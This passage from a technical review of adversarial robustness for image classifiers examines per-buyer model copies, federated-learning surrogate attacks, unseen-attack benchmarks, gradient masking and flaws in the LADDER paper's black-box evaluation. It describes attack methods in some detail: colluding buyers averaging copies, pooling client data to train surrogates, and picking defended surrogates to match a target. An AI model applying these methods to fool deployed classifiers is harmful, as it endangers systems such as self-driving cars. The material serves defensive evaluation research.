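The image and EEG studies are more convincing because they measure performance on each target model's own task. However, the target models had no adversarial training, so the studies do not show how well a method such as LADDER would protect a fine-tuned model. A provider can test this by preparing attacks on the backbone and running them against the fine-tuned model.

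### Different copies for different buyers

A seller can also hide the parameters in each buyer's copy, for example by sealing it inside a chip. If all copies are identical, an example that fools one fools them all. Zhang and colleagues describe a buyer who tests thousands of altered road signs on the classifier in their own self-driving car, then puts up one that fooled it where another buyer's car will pass. The attacker can query their own copy as often as they like but has only one or a few chances with the victim's.

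The defence is to make the copies differ in their mistakes. The seller can train each one separately from a new random starting point, but with the network that Zhang and colleagues used this took about 3,800 seconds per copy. They propose two cheaper methods that modify a finished model M. One adds a second set of class scores, R, which depends on a secret number for buyer i:

Mᵢ(x) = (M(x) + Rᵢ(x)) / ‖M(x) + Rᵢ(x)‖₁,

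where the denominator, the sum of the absolute values of the scores, only rescales the result. Small changes to the pixels make Rᵢ rise and fall steeply, as if the seller had scattered bumps and holes over a smooth surface. An attack that searches for a nearby change of label tends to fall into one of these holes, called attractors. In another buyer's copy the holes are elsewhere, so the same example usually fails.

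The other method shuffles the model's scores differently for each buyer and adds the shuffled scores to the original ones. In one copy, the score for "cat" might include part of the score for "truck", while in another copy it might include part of the score for "frog". To move a picture out of the "cat" class, the attacker has to lower both the original "cat" score and the score mixed into it, which differs between copies.

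Zhang and colleagues tested the copies with three query attacks that see only labels. The table gives the percentage of examples that fooled the attacker's copy and then also fooled the victim's, on CIFAR-10:

| How the copies differ | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 5.5 | 5.8 | 27.0 |
| Shuffled scores | 22.7 | 34.0 | 20.5 |
| Attractors | 3.7 | 2.5 | 9.2 |
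| Attractors and separate training | 3.7 | 2.5 | 5.3 |

Adding the attractors lowered clean accuracy from 96.3% to 94.5%. HopSkipJump still succeeded on 97.5% of the pictures when the attacker targeted their own copy, so the attractors did not make each copy robust by itself.

The defence weakens when several buyers collude, or when one buyer purchases several copies under different names. Every copy still contains the original model, so an example that exploits the original's own errors should work on all of them. Zhang and colleagues searched for such examples by averaging the colluding copies' outputs, which partly cancelled out the bumps and holes, and attacking the average. They kept only the examples that fooled every colluding copy. This test assumes that the colluders have reconstructed their copies' parameters. The success rate against another buyer's copy rose roughly linearly with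 the number of colluders.

In *Adaptive Attractors*, Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) try to stop this rise by varying the weight of R from picture to picture. The weight is large when the model's two highest class scores are nearly equal or very far apart, and small in between. As an attack changes the picture, the weight changes too, so the attacker has to keep adjusting to it. Under the same collusion attack, the success rate on CIFAR-10 levelled off at about 15%, even with forty copies.

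A second collusion attack, based on the boundary attack, gave a less certain result. It used at most ten copies on CIFAR-10, and its success rate was still rising slowly, so it may or may not level off.

*Adaptive Attractors* also reports that the new version makes each copy harder to attack directly, cutting HopSkipJump's success on the attacker's own copy from 97.5% to 44.3%. Part of that fall may come from a change in the test. The new paper limits the perturbation to an L2 distance of 1.0, which the 2021 paper doesn't mention, yet the new paper's figures for the old method match the 2021 figures exactly.

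### Participants in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train one model together without handing over their data. In the basic procedure, a server sends the current model to some of the clients, each trains it further on its own data, and the server averages the results into a new model. Every client in a round therefore receives the model's parameters, so a white-box test, in which the attacker knows the parameters, is appropriate.

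In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, Li, Gao and Wang (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with the data split among 100 clients. Its accuracy was 92.31% on clean images and 0.02% under white-box PGD with a budget of 8/255. With adversarial training, accuracy was 81.05% on clean images and 39.11% under the same attack.

Li and colleagues argue that real applications often hide the model's parameters from clients. Google's Gboard keyboard, for example, trains its word predictions inside an app, and an attacker would have to break into the app or decrypt its messages to read the model. But the clients still own part of the training data. In the attack that Li and colleagues study, some clients behave normally throughout training, so the server has nothing to detect. After training, these clients pool their data, train a surrogate on it and use the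 surrogate to prepare examples.

The success rate is the share of images fooling the surrogate that also fool the federated model, counting only images that both models classified correctly before the attack. With data from 20 of the 100 clients, the rate was about 90%, compared with 71.94% for a surrogate trained on all the data in one place. The difference may arise because centralised and federated training produce different models.

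The attacker needed fewer clients when the surrogate was better trained. When Li and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and added varied versions of the clients' images, the rate was 36% with one client and 48% with two. With three clients, replacing PGD with AutoAttack raised the rate above 80%. CIFAR-100, a related dataset, did not work as a substitute. The targets had no adversarial training, so these rates apply to undefended models.

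The provider can reduce the risk a little by having the server average more clients' results in each training round, which lowered the number of adversarial examples that transferred from the surrogate to the federated model.

### Where LADDER's assumption holds

The assumption that the attacker doesn't know the model's structure or parameters suits an online service whose provider trained the model privately, without starting from a public backbone. Even for such a service, LADDER's tests cover only attackers who send no queries. If the provider fine-tuned a public model, the attacker may already have most of the parameters, especially if the provider trained only the final layers.

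Copies in sealed hardware satisfy the assumption literally, since no buyer can read the parameters. But a buyer can query a near-duplicate of the victim's model, which is a much better surrogate than the separate network that Zhou and colleagues probably used for their test examples. In the offline services that they mention, the parameters are likewise secret only if the device or software protects them.

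The black-box assumption is false for downloadable models, and also for federated learning unless the software hides the current model from the clients. Zhou and colleagues also report white-box tests in an appendix. A provider who publishes a model's parameters should give those results more weight than the black-box results that make up the average rank.

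## When is a test attack new to the defence, and how far does robustness carry over?

Unseen attacks range from close relatives of the training attack to something entirely different. Switching from FGSM to PGD leaves the attacker with the same set of allowed changes, while drawing fog over a photograph can change pixels far more than any usual budget permits. A test attack can be new in at least five ways:

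| What is new | What the attacker does differently | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Searches the same set of altered images in another way | Train on FGSM, test on PGD with the same budget |
| Surrogate | Prepares the examples on another network | Train on examples from one public model, test on examples from another |
| Budget | Makes larger changes of the same kind | Train at 8/255, test at 12/255 |
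| Norm | Keeps within a different distance measure | Train on L-infinity attacks, test on L2 attacks |
| Kind of change | Alters something other than separate pixel values | Warp the image, shift its colours or add snow |

Several of these are often new at once. Every attack in LADDER's grid comes from a new source, whatever else is new about it, because Zhou and colleagues used the network under attack only to generate the rivals' training examples.

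### Close relatives in LADDER's grid

When the FGSM-trained model meets PGD examples, only the source and the algorithm are new, because the two attacks have the same budget. If their kinship helps, the FGSM-trained model should do unusually well under PGD. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Dataset | Undefended | FGSM-trained | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 29.93 | 80.91 | 56.87 (LADDER_Random) |
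| SVHN | 17.16 | 20.62 | 19.60 (JSMA-trained) |
| CelebA | 13.90 | 18.55 | 43.25 (CW-trained) |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.87 | 63.85 | 79.46 (CW-trained) |

On MNIST, the FGSM-trained model is far ahead under PGD, and the PGD-trained model leads under FGSM, with 76.2%. The two models also lead under each other's attacks on SVHN, by smaller margins. On CelebA and CIFAR-10, the CW-trained model does much better under PGD, although CW limits the L2 distance and uses a different search. Similarity between two algorithms is therefore a reason to suspect that robustness will carry over, but doesn't guarantee it.

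The white-box tests on MNIST in the appendix of the LADDER paper show most clearly that FGSM and PGD are related. The FGSM-trained model kept 76.28% accuracy under PGD, and the PGD-trained model kept 81.00% under FGSM. No other model exceeded 17.13% under PGD or 28.74% under FGSM. The FGSM-trained model's result is hard to reconcile with Mądry and colleagues' finding that FGSM training with a large budget gives no robustness to PGD. A weak PGD attack with too few steps could explain the difference.

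### A formal definition

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, define an attack by the images it can produce rather than by its algorithm. A threat model N maps each image x to the set N(x) of altered images the attacker can use, including x itself. The trainer prepares for a source threat model S, and the attacker uses a target threat model T. They call the attacker unforeseen if T is a strict superset of S, meaning the attacker can make every change the trainer prepared for and more.

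By this definition, PGD is not unforeseen to a defence trained on FGSM with the same budget and norm, because both draw perturbations from the same set. Changing the surrogate model doesn't make an attack unforeseen, but increasing the budget does. An L2 attack after L-infinity training is unforeseen only if the attacker may use both kinds of perturbation, so Dai and colleagues test on the union of the two sets. This fits a provider's situation, since an attacker who discovers a new method can still use the old ones.

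The definition assumes an attacker who always finds the worst image in the set. The adversarial risk of a model f, written L_N(f), is its average loss under such an attacker, which is the quantity that adversarial training tries to keep low. Since T(x) contains S(x), L_T(f) cannot be lower than L_S(f). To limit how much higher it can be, Dai and colleagues split the model into a feature extractor h and a final classifier g. They then measure how far the attacker can move the features, which they call the variation:

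V(h, N) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ].

Their bound is

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T),

where σ limits how fast the output of g can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output.

The most damaging image in T(x) and the most damaging one in S(x) both belong to T(x), so on average their features are at most V(h, T) apart. The classifier can multiply this distance by at most σ, and the loss function can multiply the result by at most ρ. If a model's features barely move under the new attack, its loss therefore cannot rise much above its loss under S.

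Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be quite loose. In most of their experiments, h is the whole network and g does nothing, so σ is 1. For the usual cross-entropy loss, ρ is √2. If an attack can move the class scores by a distance of 2 on average, the bound allows the loss to rise by 2.8. A model that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3, so this bound would not rule out complete failure.

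The trainer doesn't know T, so they cannot measure V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function s that sets an upper limit on the variation under the new attack, based on the variation under the known one: V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)). This must hold for every feature extractor that training might produce. Because s never decreases and s(0) = 0, the trainer can lower the limit by reducing the variation under S, without knowing T.

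Such a function doesn't always exist. If S contains only the clean image, the variation under S is zero for every model, which gives no information about T. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear s exists between Lp budgets (such as L1, L2 and L-infinity) for linear feature extractors that don't squash some directions far more than others. For neural networks they have only measurements. In 315 snapshots of ResNet-18 networks, taken during and after training, the variation under L2 and L-infinity targets stayed below a straight line with a fairly small slope.

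### Larger budgets and other norms

Dai and colleagues turned the bound into a training method, variation regularisation, which adds a penalty to ordinary adversarial training:

λ · max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂.

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The comparison between the method and standard adversarial training uses ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the table, each column marked with a plus adds one attack to the training attack, and an image counts as correct only if the model withstands both. StAdv moves pixels slightly, and ReColor shifts colours.

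| Training attack | Clean | Training attack only | + L∞ 12/255 | + L2 1.0 | + StAdv | + ReColor | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ 8/255 | 82.83 | 47.47 | 28.09 | 24.94 | 4.38 | 47.47 | 2.48 |
| L∞ 8/255, with penalty | 72.91 | 48.84 | 33.69 | 24.38 | 18.62 | 48.84 | 12.59 |
| L2 0.5 | 88.49 | 66.65 | 6.44 | 34.72 | 0.76 | 66.52 | 0.33 |
| L2 0.5, with penalty | 85.21 | 67.38 | 13.43 | 40.74 | 34.40 | 67.30 | 11.77 |

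Raising the attack budget by 50% lowered the standard L-infinity model's score by 19 points, and moving pixels slightly lowered it by 43. Shifting colours is also a new kind of change, but it did not lower the score. How different an attack looks is therefore a poor guide to how much damage it does.

The penalty helped most against StAdv. For the L-infinity model, it raised accuracy against all the attacks together from 2.48% to 12.59%, which is still close to the 10% that random guessing would achieve. It also lowered clean accuracy by almost ten points.

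Robustness at one perturbation budget still carries over poorly to others. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains one model with PGD at each of several budgets and tests every model at all of them. Each model does best at the budget it was trained for. Training at a large budget lowers accuracy on clean images and under small perturbations, while models trained at a small budget fail against stronger attacks. Modified losses such as TRADES help only slightly. A provider who tests at a single strength, as Zhou and colleagues did with FGSM and PGD, would not notice either problem.

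### Warps, snow and other kinds of change

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test, ImageNet-UA, around image changes that ordinary adversarial training leaves out. They adversarially trained 48 networks on 100 classes of ImageNet, each against one or two of eight attacks. Besides L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, they used elastic warping, fog, snow, a patterned noise called Gabor noise, and changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression stores. These distortions are also guided by gradients, so the snow attack, for instance, adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes until the model makes a mistake.

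They vary the strength of each attack because a single level can mislead. One L2-trained network seemed to withstand elastic warping at small sizes but failed at larger ones. For each attack, their score adds up a model's accuracy at six strengths and divides the total by the best accuracy that adversarial training on that same attack achieved. A score of 100 therefore means that a model does as well as one that had seen the attack. The last column averages the scores for six attacks other than L2 and L-infinity:

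| L∞ budget in training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | Mean score on six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against L-infinity attacks with a budget of up to 4/255 also helped against other attacks. Raising the budget to 16/255 improved the L-infinity score by another 17 points but lowered the mean score on unseen attacks, so someone who tested only with L-infinity attacks would have chosen a model that did worse on unseen ones. L2 training carried over better, with a mean score of up to 50.7, and training on L2 and L-infinity attacks together raised this only to 50.9.

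A 2023 version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, expands the collection to 19 attacks and moves to the full ImageNet dataset. Its main score is the mean accuracy under eight of them, all white-box: JPEG, elastic, snow, Gabor, pixelation, wood grain, colour glitches and coloured polygons. Kaufmann and colleagues checked with human viewers that the attacked images were still recognisable at the strength they use.

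An undefended ResNet-50 scored 1.6%, compared with 10.0% after L-infinity training and 13.9% after L2 training. DINOv2, a large network trained on many unlabelled pictures without adversarial examples, scored highest at 27.7%. A smaller network with L-infinity training scored 25.8%. It was more accurate than DINOv2 under the JPEG attack (52.6% against 14.3%) but less accurate under the polygon attack (8.1% against 46.2%). Neither model is robust to unseen attacks in general, and a provider would need to know which of these attacks to expect before choosing between them.

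*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) covers more strengths and compares published defences on the same attacks. It tests 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations. The types are L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, ReColor, StAdv, elastic warping, two JPEG attacks and an attack limited by an estimate of how different two images look to people.

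They also use a broader notion of novelty than the 2022 definition. The trainer has a "knowledge set" of attacks, and the attacker has their own set. The trainer has full knowledge if the two sets are the same, partial knowledge if they only overlap, and no knowledge if they have nothing in common. No model on the leaderboard had full knowledge, and the model with the best average performance had trained on only 8.84% of the attacks.

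The benchmark scores a model by comparing it with one trained on the attack being tested, as Kang and colleagues do. The best average score was 67.76 out of 100. But when only each model's worst attack counted, the best was 3.30, and every model did worse than random guessing. Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest. No model scored above 38.48 on elastic warping or 50.35 on StAdv.

Raising the average score did not always raise the worst-case score. In a separate experiment with perceptual adversarial training, longer training raised the average but lowered the worst-case score, because robustness to elastic warping declined. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average to 69.14 and left the worst-case score about the same. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally did better than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, possibly because larger networks fit the training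 attack too closely.

In all these tests, the attacker can use the model's parameters, which LADDER's setting rules out, so the low scores do not predict accuracy under transfer attacks. They do show that a model can be robust to a familiar attack and still have other weaknesses, which an attacker with a good enough surrogate might exploit.

### New surrogates: 264 transfer attacks

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) has the most informative test for transfer attacks. The attacker uses public models as surrogates, without training new ones or making repeated queries. The test pairs 24 public models with 11 algorithms, giving 264 attacks, all within an L-infinity budget.

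The defence, PubDef, trains on ready-made PGD examples from a few of the public models. Sitawarin and colleagues sort these models by how their makers trained them: normally, with L-infinity adversarial training, with L2 adversarial training, or for robustness to ordinary image damage such as noise. For CIFAR-10 they chose one model from each group, so the defence saw 4 of the 264 attacks. For the other two datasets they used three models, because public L2-trained ones were scarce. Accuracies are in per cent, and each is for the most successful attack of its kind:

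| Dataset | PubDef, clean | PubDef, seen attacks | PubDef, all 264 | White-box adversarial training, all 264 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1 | 90.3 | 88.6 | 68.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.2 | 52.6 | 50.8 | 32.8 |
| ImageNet | 78.6 | 70.6 | 63.0 | 36.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the 260 unseen attacks lowered the worst result by only 1.7 points. Sitawarin and colleagues infer that the 264 attacks may be much more alike than researchers had assumed. Their other experiments support this. When they left one group of public models out of training, accuracy under the best attack fell by 28.5 points without the L2-trained model and by 31.7 points without the model trained for image damage. But training on all 24 public models added only about one point.

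Attacks that used a new algorithm or a new model from a familiar group were thus nearly harmless, but attacks from a new group were not. Training on examples from a single L2-trained model gave over 80% accuracy against attacks from the L-infinity group, but training on examples from an L-infinity-trained model gave little protection against attacks from the L2 group.

Sitawarin and colleagues did not fully separate seen from unseen models. After choosing the training models, they tested the defence against attacks from all the public models and allowed themselves to replace a choice that worked badly. They made one replacement for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and none for CIFAR-10. A strict test would not use the networks that generate its test examples for training or for choices such as which models to train on.

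PubDef's robustness is also narrow. White-box PGD reduces its accuracy to 0%, and Sitawarin and colleagues did not test changes outside the L-infinity budget. They recommend it only for providers who can keep the parameters secret and block repeated queries.

### Defences built for unseen attacks

Perceptual adversarial training, introduced by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, replaces the pixel budget with an estimate of how different two images look to a person. The method computes features for both images with another network and measures the distance between those features. A single limit on this distance can cover a slight warp, a colour shift and faint noise.

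Dai and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained this way on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 71.6% on clean images, 64.5% under StAdv and 67.5% under ReColor, although neither attack was used in training. Under L-infinity attacks at 8/255, its accuracy was 28.7%. They point out that the perceptual limit already includes a large portion of these other attacks, so much of the method's success comes from training against a broad set of changes.

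It was weaker against an attack that searched better within the same kind of limit as in training. Under a strong perceptual attack with half the distance allowed in training, accuracy was 9.8%. The 2022 definition does not count this attack as unforeseen, because every change it can make was also allowed in training. But the attack used in training had not found the most damaging of these changes. Adding variation regularisation raised accuracy under the strong attack to 30.8% and clean accuracy slightly, to 72.5%.

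On ImageNet-UA the gains are smaller. For 100 classes, Kaufmann and colleagues report a score of 22.6% for the best Lp-trained network, 26.2% for perceptual training and 29.5% for perceptual training with variation regularisation. They also tried a simpler approach on CIFAR-10, combining L-infinity training at 8/255 with PixMix, which blends other pictures into the training images. This raised the score on unseen attacks from 41.4% to 47.4% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%.

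Some newer defences try not to depend on a training attack. Purification uses a generative model to rebuild each image before classification, which is meant to remove the perturbation. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports 65.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an L1 attack with a budget of 12, and 73.57% under an L2 attack with a budget of 1, where both norms were new to the defence. An earlier purifier, DiffPure, had only 13.51% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under the same L1 attack, so rebuilding the image doesn't ensure robustness to every norm. Purifiers are also hard to attack properly, and their measured accuracy depends on whether the attacker adapts to the rebuilding step.

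Detectors have an easier task, because they only have to recognise that somebody has altered an image. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) learns from FGSM and PGD examples made on a ResNet-18. On four other attacks it was right 93.5% to 97.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An older detection method beat it on one of the four, with 94.5% against 93.5%. When the examples came from a different type of network, the newer detector's accuracy on three attacks was 87% to 95%. These results are encouraging for new algorithms and surrogates, but they don't cover warps or weather effects.

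### Choosing the attacks to hold out

PubDef's results support the stricter protocol of holding out whole families of attacks. Two attacks belong to the same family if they search the same set of altered images or use surrogates trained in the same way. A defence that trains on one member of a family should then get no credit for withstanding another. The number of families therefore matters more than the number of attacks. For instance, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) runs AutoAttack's four algorithms under three norms, which makes 12 attacks but only three sets of altered images. The study also includes ordinary image damage as a further kind of change.

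The descriptions of two attacks are an unreliable guide to how closely related they are, so researchers can also measure this. They train one model on attack A and another on attack B, then test both on B. If the model trained on A does nearly as well as the one trained on B, the attacks are closely related for that dataset and network. Kang and colleagues' scores include this comparison, but LADDER's grid does not because the necessary results are in the withheld cells.

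The test should include several strengths of each attack and at least one attack that moves pixels, since attacks of that kind were the hardest to defend against in MultiRobustBench. Developers also need some unseen attacks for choosing settings. Kaufmann and colleagues reserve their eight main attacks for the final score and offer the other eleven for tuning.

Applied to LADDER's SVHN grid, the family rule treats FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack as related and excludes the FGSM-trained and PGD-trained models from all three columns. Recalculating the ranks this way worsens the FGSM-trained model's average from 4.83 to 6.50 and the PGD-trained model's from 4.17 to 5.75. LADDER improves from 3.71 to 3.14 and stays first, but the JSMA-trained model is almost level at 3.17. The original rule therefore favoured the FGSM-trained and PGD-trained models on this dataset, but it also made LADDER's lead over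 its closest rival look larger.

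## Can a black-box test make a weak defence look strong?

A black-box test can make a weak defence look strong if the attack is too weak to fool even an undefended model, or if it fools its surrogate model but not the target. LADDER's MNIST results contain examples of both.

### Attack columns that barely attack

On MNIST, three of the six attacks in LADDER's grid (CW, AutoAttack and the attack by Song and colleagues) do no noticeable harm to an undefended model. Some accuracies under attack, given below in per cent, exceed clean accuracy because they were measured on different images. Song and colleagues' method generates new images, and the AutoAttack figures are all consistent with a set of 4,500 digits rather than MNIST's full 10,000.

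| Model | Clean | CW | Song | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.13 | 99.09 | 99.82 | 99.56 |
| LADDER | 99.12 | 98.90 | 99.82 | 99.36 |
| JSMA-trained | 98.56 | 98.56 | 99.87 | 98.69 |
| Song-trained | 97.23 | 96.87 | – | 96.69 |
| FGSM-trained | 92.31 | 90.58 | 95.53 | 92.22 |
| PGD-trained | 90.79 | 90.67 | 94.44 | 90.36 |

These columns mostly measure clean accuracy again. Every model's accuracy under AutoAttack is within 0.54 points of its clean accuracy, and under CW it is within 1.73 points. A defence that lowers clean accuracy therefore ranks lower in four of the seven columns. This hurts the FGSM-trained and PGD-trained models most, although each ranks first under the attack used to train the other.

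Zhou and colleagues point out that no other adversarially trained model does better than LADDER under CW or AutoAttack. But the undefended model does better than LADDER under both, so these scores are no evidence that LADDER defends against anything.

On the other datasets, fewer attacks fail to lower the undefended model's accuracy. Song and colleagues' attack fails on SVHN (99.42% accuracy, against 93.85% on clean images) and CelebA (92.05%, against 91.40%). On CIFAR-10, every attack lowers the undefended model's accuracy by at least eight percentage points.

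One possible reason is that CW looks for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, so its examples lie just across the surrogate's boundary between two classes. Another network's boundary may run slightly further away. A more basic problem is that Zhou and colleagues probably ran the attacks with settings too weak to work on any model. In the appendix's white-box tests, the attacks had access to the undefended model's parameters but still left it with 96.88% accuracy under CW, 90.72% under JSMA and 98.28% under Song and colleagues' attack. Carlini and Wagner had reported success on every image, and Papernot and colleagues a 97% success rate for JSMA on handwritten digits.

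To catch this, a tester can run each attack on the undefended model before ranking the defences, and strengthen or drop any attack that hardly lowers the model's accuracy. On MNIST, only FGSM and PGD would clearly pass this check. JSMA, for example, lowers accuracy by only about five points.

### The same models with their parameters exposed

The FGSM and PGD columns do contain real attacks, but their results depend heavily on the attacker's access. These are the MNIST accuracies in per cent when the attacker works without the model's parameters and with them:

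| Model | FGSM, black-box | FGSM, white-box | PGD, black-box | PGD, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 46.60 | 1.80 | 29.93 | 0.69 |
| FGSM-trained | – | – | 80.91 | 76.28 |
| JSMA-trained | 57.80 | 11.24 | 51.04 | 2.08 |
| PGD-trained | 76.20 | 81.00 | – | – |
| CW-trained | 59.20 | 6.29 | 44.62 | 1.41 |
| Song-trained | 55.60 | 28.74 | 49.91 | 17.13 |
| LADDER_Random | 64.40 | 25.80 | 56.87 | 8.52 |
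| LADDER | 55.80 | 19.60 | 49.20 | 9.02 |

LADDER keeps 49.20% accuracy under black-box PGD and 9.02% under white-box PGD. The CW-trained model, which has the best average rank on MNIST, falls from 44.62% to 1.41%, so an attacker who has its parameters can break it almost as completely as the undefended model. Black-box accuracy is also a poor guide to which models will be more accurate under white-box attack. The JSMA-trained, Song-trained and LADDER models are within two points of one another under black-box PGD, but their white-box accuracies are 2.08%, 17.13% and 9.02%.

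Even the white-box figures may be too high. Zhou and colleagues do not say how many steps their PGD attack takes, and the white-box table does not include AutoAttack.

Zhou and colleagues also attack the models with LADDER's own examples, again with access to the parameters. LADDER is 98.23% accurate on these for MNIST, 74.04% for SVHN and 89.80% for CelebA, compared with 69.78%, 42.48% and 83.85% for the undefended model. The five rivals gain at most 3.55 points over the undefended model on MNIST and do worse than it on the other two datasets. Of the six defences, only LADDER was trained on examples of this kind, but Zhou and colleagues take the results as proof of its efficacy. The same LADDER model for MNIST is 9.02% accurate under PGD.

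### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

White-box tests can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Attacks such as PGD follow the gradient, so they fail if a model's gradients are useless, even when adversarial examples exist close to the input. Researchers call this gradient masking.

A black-box test can make a weak defence look strong after a change to the model that leaves every label the same. Suppose a model chooses between two classes and the right class's score leads by m. The usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its slope with respect to m has size 1/(1 + eᵐ). For m = 5, the slope is about 0.007, which is small but enough to guide an attacker. If the maker multiplies all the scores by 20, the lead becomes 100 and the slope falls below 10⁻⁴³, which ordinary software will usually round to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. But the same altered images fool both versions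 of the model, because multiplying the scores does not change which one is highest.

Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened outputs, had roughly this effect. It stopped several early attacks, but Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image whether or not the network used it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences presented at one leading conference as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some included steps with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some made the gradient vanish or explode. New attacks that worked around these obstacles broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

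They also list warning signs, one of which is a black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box attack. This is suspicious because an attacker with the model's parameters can do everything that one without them can. LADDER is less accurate under white-box PGD than under black-box PGD, as expected, so its low white-box score is not a sign of masking. The PGD-trained model, however, is more accurate under white-box FGSM (81.00%) than under black-box FGSM (76.20%). Masking could explain this, but so could a difference in test images, since the black-box column probably uses only 500.

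Black-box tests are therefore useful even for a model whose parameters are public. A transfer attack takes its gradients from the surrogate, so gradient masking in the target does not stop it. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) describe an early study in which adversarial training with small perturbations led to gradient masking. A black-box attack with twice the perturbation budget bypassed the defence.

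Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advise researchers in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) to assume that the attacker knows the defence and to design attacks specifically against it. But it is difficult to make these adaptive attacks strong enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, most of which their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks, and found that no single strategy worked against all of them.

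A fixed set of test examples, like the one in LADDER's grid, leaves out this adaptation. Every model is tested on the same pictures, and nobody has tried to find LADDER's particular weaknesses.

### When the attacker really has no parameters

Many real attackers cannot see the model they are attacking, so a white-box score may understate how well a defence protects a model whose parameters are secret. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) consider transfer attacks the most realistic threat. They argue that companies guard their parameters closely and can limit queries, whereas a transfer attack needs only one submission to the target.

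Djilani and colleagues measured how much secrecy helps. They ran 14 black-box attacks on nine defended ImageNet models, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Their success rate counts images on which the attack changed the model's answer. The transfer attacks below used an ordinary surrogate, and Square is the query attack that AutoAttack also includes. The rates are in per cent:

| Defended target | Best transfer attack | Square | White-box AutoAttack |
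|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.27 | 20.58 | 50.53 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.92 | 16.05 | 43.84 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 1.07 | 8.56 | 25.95 |
| Swin-L | 1.14 | 8.65 | 25.98 |

LGV, the best transfer attack on the defended ResNet-50, succeeded 90.11% of the time on an undefended ResNet-50. In a separate comparison, running the transfer attacks five times as long raised their success rate against the defended ResNet-50 by only about three percentage points at most.

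For these models, white-box scores overstate what an attacker without the parameters can achieve. Models that resisted AutoAttack better also tended to resist the black-box attacks better, although the trend disappeared among the strongest models. An ensemble that mixes a defended model with an ordinary one was an exception. It ranked second against AutoAttack on the public leaderboard but often did worse against transfer attacks than models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that examples made on ordinary surrogates exploited the ensemble's ordinary model.

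High white-box robustness is a fairly good sign of black-box robustness, but the reverse does not hold. PubDef, for example, withstood most transfer attacks, but its accuracy fell to zero under white-box PGD. A provider who relies on keeping parameters secret therefore has to know whether the surrogates in the test were good enough.

### Surrogates that match the target

The transfer rates in the last table come from undefended surrogates. An attacker who suspects the target is defended can choose a defended surrogate, and many such models are public.

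Fenaux and colleagues compared the two choices with nine attacks on 163 target models, using another 18 models as surrogates. The budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They tried three defended surrogates on each dataset: the least robust, the median and the most robust under white-box AutoAttack. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in points:

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
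|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.43 | 2.54 | 33.21 | 1.70 |
| Least robust defended | 14.72 | 7.15 | 5.36 | 3.41 |
| Median defended | 20.85 | 9.00 | 8.16 | 4.22 |
| Most robust defended | 22.23 | 8.27 | 7.75 | 4.38 |

Attacks worked best when the surrogate matched the target. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an undefended surrogate lowered accuracy by 4.61 points, and the best from a defended surrogate lowered it by 17.19 points. A test with only undefended surrogates would have missed almost three-quarters of the 17.19-point drop.

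The robustness of the defended surrogate mattered much less. Fenaux and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 attacks with ten surrogates of increasing robustness and found correlations ranging from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. They conclude that robustness is not a significant factor, but ten models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

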